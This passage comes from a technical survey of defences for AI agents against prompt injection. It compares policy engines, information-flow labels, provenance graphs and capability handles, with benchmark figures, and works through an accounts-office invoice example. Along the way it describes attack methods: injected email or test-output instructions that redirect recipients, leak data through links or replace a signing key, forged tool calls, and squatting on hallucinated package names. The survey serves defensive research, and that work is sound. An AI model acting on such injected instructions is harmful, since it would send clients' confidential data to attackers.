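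The prototype also blocks any call that draws on more than one earlier step. The invoice email takes its address from the saved email and its attachment from the folder listing, so the prototype would probably block it.

### Who writes the policy, and what does it cost?

The main objection to all of these systems is that they need a correct and complete policy to begin with. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this point about Progent, whose firm guarantees depend heavily on policies that people write by hand and can easily get wrong.

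An incomplete policy can still be safe if the engine blocks everything that no rule allows. A forgotten rule then delays the clerk's work but doesn't cause an invoice to go to a stranger. Blocking by default doesn't help when a rule is too broad, such as one that lets the agent email anyone.

Another reply is that models can write the rules. This reduces the work, but people then have to check the expansions in Progent, the conditions in VeriGuard, or the written document and the list of conditions in NOMOS. A compiler that turns a staff handbook into rules also doesn't resolve the handbook's ambiguities.

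The cost of a policy shows up in the harmless tasks that an agent no longer completes. The banking figures below all come from Yu and colleagues' tests with the same model, and the completion rates there are for runs without an attack:

| System and test | Successful attacks or violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe robot tasks | None in ten hazard categories | 58.6% → 54.3% |
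| Progent, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench shop | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

The banking tests included only 16 different tasks, so the difference between 62.5% and 70.8% could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues' own tests suggest a smaller drop with Progent. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier version of Shi and colleagues' paper reported a drop from 79.4% to 76.3% across AgentDojo.

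The airline agent completed more tasks with the gate because the benchmark counts a forbidden booking change as a failure, and the agent could try something else when the gate refused one. The gain on a single attempt is within the range of chance, but the gain in tasks completed on two, three or four attempts in a row is not.

NOMOS interfered with harmless tasks much more on AgentDojo, reducing the share completed by between 5 and 76 percentage points across the four sets of tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all of the variation to whether the harmless task uses a target that the agent found by reading. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill itself. The gate refuses the payment whether the bill is genuine or an attacker has altered it.

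The invoice job is a task of this kind, because the agent finds `billing@northwind.example` in a saved email. A strict rule would refuse the address, while a rule that accepts any address from the client's folder would also accept an attacker's address if it appeared there. The company can add the address to its register beforehand or have the clerk confirm it, but in both cases a person has to establish that it belongs to Northwind.

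## How can a check tell where a name came from?

The clerk needs to confirm fewer addresses if the harness records each value's provenance, meaning the sources it came from. Suppose the clerk types "Send Northwind its March invoice at `billing@northwind.example`." The clerk has chosen the recipient, and the agent only copies the address. If the clerk gives no address and the agent finds the same one in the saved email, whoever wrote the email has chosen the recipient. The two `send_email` calls are identical, so a rule based only on the call has to treat them the same way.

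A name in a tool call can have three origins:

| Origin | In the invoice job | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted instructions | An address in the clerk's request | The clerk |
| Retrieved content | An address in the saved email | Whoever wrote the email |
| The model's invention | `invoices@northwind.example`, which appears nowhere but looks plausible | Nobody |

"Trusted" describes authority here, not accuracy. The clerk can mistype an address, and the one in the email may well be right.

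The simplest check searches the conversation for the address. This catches an invented address but passes an attacker's address in the saved email, because that address appears in the conversation. To tell the attacker's address from a legitimate one, the harness has to record the source of each piece of text when it arrives and keep that record attached to the text.

### Labels and how they combine

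Such a note is called a label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply a method that computer scientists developed in the 1970s. In its simplest form, every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The two labels are ordered, written T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. When software derives a value from two others, the new value gets the join of their labels, written ⊔:

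T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

If the agent writes a cover note from the clerk's wording and a sentence in the saved email, the note is untrusted.

A second kind of label, for secrecy, lists who may read the data. The join of two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists. Suppose the clerk and Northwind may read the invoice, while the clerk and the sales manager may read an internal price list. Only the clerk may read a message that draws on both, so the agent can't send it to Northwind.

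Costa and colleagues then define two rules. Under the first, a call with real consequences may proceed only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted, though a policy can exempt arguments such as the text of a message. Under the second, data may go only to people listed as readers on its label. An injected instruction can still influence the agent under the second rule, but the rule limits where the data can go. It would keep Northwind's invoice from a stranger if somebody had listed Northwind's real addresses as readers.

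### One label for the whole conversation

A language model reads the entire conversation before it writes each reply, and the harness can't determine which parts influenced the result. The cautious solution is to label each reply with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. In the invoice job, the clerk's request is trusted, and so is the folder listing if only staff can name files. Once the agent reads the saved email, the conversation and every later call become untrusted, so the first rule blocks `send_email` even when the clerk typed the address.

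Secrecy labels accumulate in the same way. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one secrecy level per session, from public to restricted. The level can rise but never fall, and the system ends the session if the next call would break a rule at the current level. The researchers tested combinations from their own set of 16 policies, which govern 32 tools. The default mode, in which every tool must be cleared for the most secret data in the session, blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These are shares of possible combinations, and agents may use the permitted ones more often, but the results suggest that a session-wide label quickly restricts an agent that needs several tools.

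### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the problem by planning before the agent reads any outside text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the design. For the invoice job it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the saved email, extracts the billing address, finds the March PDF and sends it.
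2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable with a tag that records its source.
5. Before `send_email` runs, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

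An injected instruction in the email reaches only the second model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that the injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong. But a wrong answer can still misdirect the invoice, because the fixed plan sends it to whatever address the second model returns. The tags and the policy protect against this.

It therefore matters which arguments the policy tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a CaMeL agent that extracts a sender's address from an email and sends a reminder there. The agent's policy tests the labels of the subject and the body, which an injection can't change, but not that of the address. This may be enough for a harmless reminder, but the accounts office would need to test the recipient as well. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) confirms that a CaMeL policy can block a confidential document from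 going to an unauthorised recipient even if the second model took the address from a malicious source.

Tags can also miss text that affects a choice between trusted values. Suppose the clerk's request produces a plan to send the PDF to the print shop if Northwind's email asks for a paper copy, and to the registered address otherwise. Both addresses carry trusted tags because they come from trusted sources, but the email determines which one is used. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow data but ignore such branches are not enough for every plan. Costa and colleagues accept a similar gap for secrecy. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the secret data it read, but closing this gap would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads a secret.

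The larger drawback of a fixed plan is that some requests can't be planned in advance. If the clerk types "Deal with Northwind's email," the planning model can't write the program without the email's contents.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation. If a part would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES inserts the stored text just before the call runs. The conversation stays trusted because the model never sees the stored text.

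In the invoice job, the agent could then read the saved email and still send the PDF to an address the clerk had typed. It could also quote the email in the message, because the policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. If the address came from the email, its variable would carry the label U, and the policy would block the call or refer it to the clerk.

When the model needs information from a variable, it can open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted from then on, or query an isolated second model that must answer in a fixed format. FIDES records the format in the label, because a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, while free text can contain a whole instruction. A policy might therefore let the agent act on the answer to "Does this email ask for the March invoice?" but not on the answer to "Which address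 does it give?"

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded, so hiding text is not enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss of completed tasks under FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because the unprotected agent may do anything without asking, while many real products ask a person before every consequential call. They therefore counted how many tasks each agent finished without needing approval, and how many approvals the successful runs needed in total. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

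| Agent | Tasks finished without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| One label for the conversation | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia, the group's own agent, uses the same enforcement as FIDES but tells the model about the labels and rules so that the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten calls. The user then has to read the email carefully, because the endorsement also covers any injected instruction in it.

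Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without people, assuming that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every attack. The finding that no attack succeeded depends partly on this assumption. The results also vary with the model. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia 19.2, though FIDES finished slightly more tasks overall.

### Rules over the history of a call

A graph can record the details of where a value came from, which a label only summarises. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE (formerly PCAS) that records each message, tool call and result as a node, with an edge to each later event that may depend on it. Before a call runs, FORGE applies rules to everything the call may depend on. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research whose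 queries always finish on a finite set of facts.

One of the paper's examples defines taint in two steps:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.

The second rule applies repeatedly, so it follows a chain of any length. Two similar rules trace secrets. A final rule denies a message to an outsider if the message is both tainted and dependent on a secret.

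This rule would stop an injected email from making the agent send the payroll to a stranger, but it would also stop the ordinary invoice job, in which the agent also reads an outside email, opens a confidential file and sends it to an outsider. The graph alone doesn't solve this, because FORGE treats each model reply as dependent on every message the model was given, so in a single conversation the taint rule works much like a single label applied to everything.

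The graph is more useful for rules about particular events. In one of the group's tests, several agents queried a database of drug labels, and each needed a supervisor's approval first. The approval had to be in that agent instance's own history, so one agent couldn't use another's. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly.

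For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules that check whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether its target has an acceptable origin. They compared these with FIDES's rules, running both in FORGE on an agent that used GPT-4o. Each configuration went through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks, five times over. In the runs below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

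| Added protection | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only tools that a model picked from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The low figure for FIDES's rules, 33.2%, probably understates how well FIDES as a whole performs. The group applied the rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, which doesn't hide untrusted text from the planning model. The result is close to the 35.5% that Kolluri and colleagues measured with one label for the whole conversation. FORGE's provenance rules also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed by about a quarter.

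A separate test by Palumbo and colleagues is much weaker evidence because it ran only five trials per agent. An agent restrained only by a prompt leaked a secret document in all five trials, and an agent under FORGE leaked it in none, but zero leaks in five trials is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 45%.

FORGE can check only the actions that pass through the parts of the harness it monitors. For example, if a shell command copies the saved email into a new file, the harness may not detect that the file holds untrusted text. Other systems, however, can label files by watching system calls.

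### Labels for single fields and for refusals

In FORGE's graph, a tool result is a single event, but its fields may have different sources. Suppose staff enter the client names in the customer register, while clients can change their own email addresses through a web portal. A single label for the whole record would mark either the names as untrusted or the addresses as trusted. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor called ARM that labels each field separately. It uses five levels of trust, from the lowest for descriptions supplied by tool servers to the highest for the operator's standing instructions, and a value takes the lowest level among its sources. Someone still has to specify which fields outsiders can edit. Otherwise each field inherits the record's label, and labeling fields separately adds nothing.

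ARM also records refused calls, because a refusal can reveal information. If the agent asks for a payroll file and the harness returns "permission denied," the agent has learned that the file probably exists. It could then mention this in an email, and a check using ordinary labels would pass the email because no payroll data reached the agent. ARM therefore draws an edge from each refused call to the next call and blocks any call that depends on such an edge. It uses the order of events because it can't detect whether the refusal influenced the model.

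This heuristic could be very disruptive, because when an agent guesses a wrong path and then corrects itself, the correct call would be blocked too. If implemented exactly as published, the algorithm would record that second refusal and link it to the third call, so one mistake could block the rest of the session. A harness can avoid much of the leak by giving the same answer for forbidden and missing files, but this makes honest mistakes harder for the agent to correct.

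Chinaei tested ARM on only three hand-built attacks, one for each feature that the graph adds. ARM blocked all three, while a deliberately simple check that searched the history for each value missed them all. No language model ran in these tests, and Chinaei did not measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls.

### Asking a model only for the origin

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge where an argument came from, but fixed rules determine whether the call may run. Before each call, ActGov fills in a short record for the rules to check. Ordinary software supplies facts such as the tool's name and any approval still outstanding. An isolated model supplies the facts that require reading, such as whether an argument comes from an untrusted source, choosing from a fixed list of answers.

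The rules have three layers. The first limits the agent to the tools and resources the task needs, the second prohibits certain actions in all cases, and the third sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as an address of uncertain origin. Another model drafts the rules before deployment, and administrators review them. Because the records have a finite number of possible values, a constraint solver can search all of them for a case that would break a stated safety requirement.

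For the invoice, the isolated model might identify the saved email as the source of the address. Unlike labels, the model can distinguish an address the clerk typed from one in the email, even though both are in the same conversation. But its answer is a judgement, so it can be wrong. If it attributes the attacker's address to the clerk, the rules receive a false fact, and the solver's proof gives no protection.

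Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Protection | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
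| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ActGov's advantage is on AgentDyn, since Progent completed more of the harmless tasks on AgentDojo. ActGov's rule-writing model had also practised on half of each benchmark's attack cases before being tested on the other half. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 60% to 10% when AgentDyn was run with the AgentDojo rules, and from 75.5% to 22.4% when AgentDojo was run with the AgentDyn rules. No attack succeeded in either case, but an agent that completes so few tasks has few chances to do harm. A company would therefore need to prepare rules for its own tools and tasks, and probably revise them when either changes.

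The figures for CaMeL also need caution. Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their test setup, and it completed no AgentDyn task with any of the four models. Much of this result may be because a fixed plan can't follow instructions that the agent discovers while working, but the adaptation may also have contributed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's penalty on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will fall as models get better at writing plans.

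### Names the model made up

Labels offer little protection against invented names. Suppose the agent has read only the clerk's request and the folder listing, both trusted, and guesses `invoices@northwind.example`. The join of two trusted labels is trusted, so the invented address is labeled trusted too. The label depends only on what the model had read when it wrote the address, so it can't show whether the address appeared there. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow rules can't rule out hallucinations, which are plausible statements or names that a model makes up.

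The harness can use the search that failed against injection to require that a recipient or an account number appear exactly in the user's request, in the company's register, or in another source the policy accepts. This works only for names the agent should copy. When the clerk asked for the March invoice, the agent correctly composed the name `2026-03-invoice.pdf`, which doesn't appear in the request. For paths, the harness can instead check whether the name appeared in a folder listing.

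Software packages are riskier because anyone can register an unused name in most public registries. If the accounts agent invents a name for a PDF library, the installation may fail. But somebody may already have registered that name, perhaps after noticing that models tend to suggest it, and installing the package can run that person's code. Checking that the package exists therefore doesn't help. The company can limit the agent to a list of approved packages with fixed versions and cryptographic hashes, and have a person review any addition.

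A web address that the agent composes can leak data even if the page is harmless, because the request carries the whole address to the server. For example, an injected instruction might tell the agent to add the invoice total to the end of a link. The harness can check whether the exact address was already public, for instance by looking it up in a search index built without access to the user's data. If it was, the address can't contain anything private from this conversation, though the choice between several public addresses could still reveal a little. The harness has to repeat the check after every redirect. It will also stop some legitimate links, such as a supplier's private link to one invoice, and refer them to the clerk. An address that passes may still lead to a page with injected instructions, so the harness should label the returned content as untrusted.

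### Did the model make the call at all?

All of these checks assume that the call came from the model. In August 2026 two security researchers, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel that broke this assumption. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the software accepted data formatted as a tool call without checking that a model had produced it. In several cases no model ran, so instructions in the prompt and the model's refusals had no effect. The flaws differed in what an attacker needed beforehand, and an attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed.

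The three companies made these repairs:

| Company | Repair |
|---|---|
| AWS | Its managed service rejects tool calls that the caller supplies |
| Google | Its agent kit compares each approval with the tool and arguments of the original call, and rejects tool calls inside user messages |
| Vercel | Its software requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches a tool and input the model actually produced |

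Customers of AWS's managed service don't have to do anything. Users of the other products need at least version 2.5.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, 1.0.29 of Vercel's `harness-codex`, or 1.0.28 of Vercel's `harness-opencode`. The public advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

With these repairs, the harness can confirm that a model produced the call. But a call is also genuine when the model is following an injected instruction, so the harness still has to check where the arguments came from.

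AWS left similar behaviour in place in Strands, its open-source agent library. According to Ingber and Ivgi, the company considers this the customer's responsibility. In its documentation, AWS now tells developers to build the message history inside their own application and not from input a caller can influence. An auditor of a Strands agent should therefore check who can write to that history.

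## Can the agent be given handles in place of names?

In the checks described so far, the agent writes a name and software decides whether the call may use it. The harness could instead give the agent capabilities, which carry their own permission, so that a name picked up from an email would not give the agent access to anything. A classic argument for capabilities begins with a compiler that overwrote a company's billing records in the 1970s.

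### A compiler with two masters

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story he calls "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to its own file, `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

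The billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't refuse files in SYSX either, since some users might have legitimate access to them. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the call didn't cover permissions for things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen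 "and"s and "or"s.

He calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two masters and couldn't keep their authority apart. The user supplied the file's name, the permission came from the licence, and the operating system combined them when it opened the file. A capability keeps the name and the permission together. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging file. Someone who knew only the name `(SYSX)BILL` would have no capability to supply.

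An agent's harness is in the same position as the compiler, because the service account supplies the permission while the author of a saved email may supply the name. Capabilities remove this mismatch, but a user who is allowed to write to the billing file could still pass the wrong capability, and a malicious compiler could misuse any capability it received.

### The invoice job with handles

A language model can't hold an unforgeable reference, because it only produces text. The harness can instead keep the real references in a table and give the model a short label for each, called a handle, much as Linux does with file descriptors. The model can write any label, but the label works only if the harness has entered it in that agent's table.

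When the clerk types "Send Northwind its March invoice," trusted code looks up Northwind in the customer register, opens the PDF and issues two handles:

| Handle | Object | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice-1` | The open file `2026-03-invoice.pdf` | Read |
| `recipient-1` | `accounts@northwind.example`, from the register | Send one message |

The agent then calls `send_email(recipient-1, invoice-1)`. This version of the tool has no field for an address or a path. If the saved email contains a request to send invoices to `billing@northwind-pay.example`, the agent can copy that address into its message but can't send anything there. Text that looks like the path of another client's invoice also has no effect, because no software resolves it.

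The agent can't use the real `billing@northwind.example` either. It has to tell the clerk about the request, and the clerk can have the trusted code issue another handle.

### Narrowing, lending and taking back

The holder of a capability can derive a weaker one from it but never a stronger one. This is called attenuation, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes it a basic rule of its design. If the accounts agent asks a sub-agent to write a cover note, it can pass on a read-only handle for the March PDF and keep the recipient handle, so the sub-agent can read the invoice but can't send it.

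Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, state the rule exactly. A grant lists the kinds of data its holder may carry (labels), the permitted operations, the permitted destinations (sinks), and how many more times the holder may delegate (depth). A child grant is valid only if

labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent)
depth(child) < depth(parent)

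The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's.

The harness can make a handle expire after ten minutes or a single call. It can also revoke a handle early, along with everything derived from it. This matters when sub-agents take work from a queue, because one may start after the clerk has cancelled the job. In a test of five such cases, an allowlist let every late transmission through because the destination was still on the list, while DelegateGuard blocked all five. Revocation can't recall an email that has already been sent. A short-lived handle may also expire while waiting for human approval, so the harness should issue it after the clerk answers the prompt.

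If the sub-agent runs on another machine, the harness can send it a signed token instead of a table entry. A token is text, so an agent under an attacker's influence might copy it into an email. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) therefore proposes keeping private keys in a separate module, where the model never sees them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that ties each short-lived token to one agent's identity, so a stolen copy is useless to anyone else. An agent can add restrictions to its token, but removing one invalidates the signature. The broker, about 160 lines of Python, blocked all four kinds of attack tested, while an ordinary setup blocked none.

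Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) found in *Authority Is Not a String*, using a system called CapScope, that separate grants for each agent can make a large difference. In their example, one coding agent runs a project's tests and another edits the source code. An attacker plants a message in the test output, telling whichever agent reads it to replace a signing key in the source. A policy shared by both agents has to allow source edits, because repairing the code requires them. CapScope gives that permission only to the editing agent, so the testing agent, which reads the message, can't act on it.

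Before any agent reads the project, CapScope has a model predict the permissions the task will need from the user's request and the project's file names. This prediction sets the limit for all later grants. The group compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs each:

| Restriction | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
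| Fixed rules against familiar dangers | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

Much of the extra time was probably spent on retries, because the model often repeated calls that CapScope had refused. All three remaining attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent receives.

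CapScope is a compromise between names and handles. Its agents write paths and commands as text, and the harness checks these against each agent's permissions. Existing tools therefore keep working, but the harness still has to interpret the text correctly.

### A token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a new token whenever an agent wants to call a tool. The agent submits the call together with a declared intent, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

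- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
- The policy allows the tool for the declared intent.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any tokens that the policy requires first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination of permissions.

The signed token names the action, resource, intent, agent and session, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for a transfer lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent presents the token to a gateway, which checks its signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and whether anyone has revoked it. The gateway also confirms that the right agent is presenting the token and that the call matches the approved action and resource.

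When a token has been delegated, the gateway checks every delegation back to the policy engine. Each delegation can shorten the token's lifetime and reduce the number of calls it allows, but must keep the same action and resource. An agent with a token for Northwind's whole folder therefore couldn't narrow it to one PDF for a sub-agent.

The sample transfer token's resource is `bank_account/transfers`, which doesn't identify a recipient, so the model still writes the recipient as a string. AgentCap's tokens therefore don't fully combine designation and permission in Hardy's sense. AgentCap addresses this gap by checking provenance. The policy marks the recipient as a protected argument, and the engine rejects any value that appears only in untrusted content. In the invoice job, it would reject the address from the saved email unless a trusted source, such as the clerk's request, also contained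 it. The declared intent is weaker protection because the model supplies it.

The trust score could make AgentCap awkward to use. An agent starts at 0.8 by default and loses 30% of its score after each refused or abnormal call. A normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for transfers. With the default settings, a single refusal would therefore lower the score to 0.56 and block new transfers until the agent had made 79 normal calls.

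Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injection. The arrows show the change when they added AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
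| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there were no attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. In the comparison between the two systems, Progent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks and AgentCap completed 78.4%.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote these policies from the benchmarks' own tools and tasks, an advantage that a company's policies would lack, although they fixed the policies before the test runs. They ran each configuration only once. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a source that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

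Issuing and checking themselves take well under a millisecond per call. AgentCap can also analyse a policy before deployment. For a customer-service policy, this analysis showed that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because a prerequisite conflicted with a ban on combining permissions.

### Capabilities in a program's types

Some systems have the agent write a short program and check it with a compiler before running it. The compiler can then reject a program that uses ordinary text where a handle is required. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes one such system, ELBA, built in Haskell. Its file-reading function accepts only a value of type `Path`, which the agent can't create from text alone. A program that passes the text `"/etc/passwd"` to this function won't compile.

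Trusted code gives the program a `Path` for one folder, and the program can narrow it to a file inside that folder by adding a relative name. ELBA resolves the name when the program runs and rejects it if it leads outside the folder. If the program starts a sub-agent, the compiler applies the same limits to the sub-agent's code, or stricter ones if the program sets them.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which uses the Scala language and records in a value's type which capabilities the value retains. A program can receive access to a folder for the length of one block of code. If the block returns a function that would read a file from the folder later, the compiler rejects the program because the function retains the folder capability. The call that opens the block still takes the folder's name as text, so the accounts office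 would need trusted code to restrict which folders the agent could request.

In a test on a project with secret files, TACIT kept the secrets out of the agent's output in all 131 trials with each of two models. Without the protection, one model leaked secrets in two trials and the other in 11. Agents that wrote Scala completed about as many tasks as agents that made ordinary tool calls. They did slightly better on τ²-bench and resolved 41.7% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 43.3% for agents that made ordinary tool calls.

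*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's code call the model again while it runs. The variables available at that point determine what the new code may use. On τ²-bench, the paper's stronger model solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, though the paper describes the results as on par.

In a harsher test of ELBA's information-flow rules, Zhou and colleagues forced sub-agents to follow injected instructions. With the rules on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models, but the agents completed only 294 to 351 of the users' tasks, compared with 494 to 558 with the rules off. The test used a simulated chat service, so it doesn't measure how ELBA's file handles affect task completion.

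### The wrong handle

A handle works even if it refers to the wrong object. If the customer register contains both Northwind Ltd and Northwind Trading, the trusted code may open the wrong company's invoice. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind by changing the grants but not DelegateGuard's checks. None of 45 attacks succeeded with correct grants, but 30 did when one external destination was added for convenience. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to transmit, blocked all the legitimate work instead.

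The best defence of handles on this point is that the trusted code chooses once, before the agent reads anything an attacker may have written. An auditor can read that code and the list of grants it issued. When two clients match, the code can ask the clerk which one is meant. A model that has to interpret the clerk's sentence may still misunderstand it, but a saved email can't influence the model if it sees only the request, as CaMeL's planning model does.

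The agent can also choose the wrong handle even when every handle is correct. Suppose the clerk asks it to send invoices to twelve clients, and it receives twelve file handles and twelve recipient handles. There are 144 possible pairs of file and recipient, and 132 of them would send an invoice to the wrong client. The harness can prevent this by issuing twelve delivery handles, each tying one PDF to one recipient. Another solution is to start a separate sub-agent for each client. With delivery handles, the trusted code matches invoices to clients, and the agent does little more than write the cover notes. That seems sensible for routine invoices, though it leaves less reason to use an agent.

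Handles don't control what the agent writes in a cover note. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores content. If the monitor allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also allow a secret one, because the two requests differ only in content. In a test with longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs, and all nine remaining leaks went through a public code-review comment that the task was allowed to post. An accounts agent that had read an internal price list could quote it to Northwind in the same way, so the office would also need secrecy labels or a check on the message.

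### Unforeseen names and ordinary tools

Some tasks need files that nobody can list beforehand. If the clerk types "Find out why Northwind's balance differs from ours," the agent has to explore. The trusted code can give it a handle for Northwind's folder, and each listing can return handles for the files inside. The agent can then discover new names, but only within places it may already use. Directories in KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped to build, also work through capabilities. However, a handle for a broad folder brings back the risk that the agent will pick the wrong file.

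When the agent needs something outside the folder, it can ask for another handle. CapScope can let the user approve one extra permission, and the model can't approve its own request. Bouras and colleagues switched this feature off in their tests. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source, which a user could have granted. Larger tasks may need many more approvals, but the tests didn't measure how many.

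Most existing tools expect plain text. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Each lets developers choose which tools an agent may call, but none checks by default whether a particular account or amount is authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

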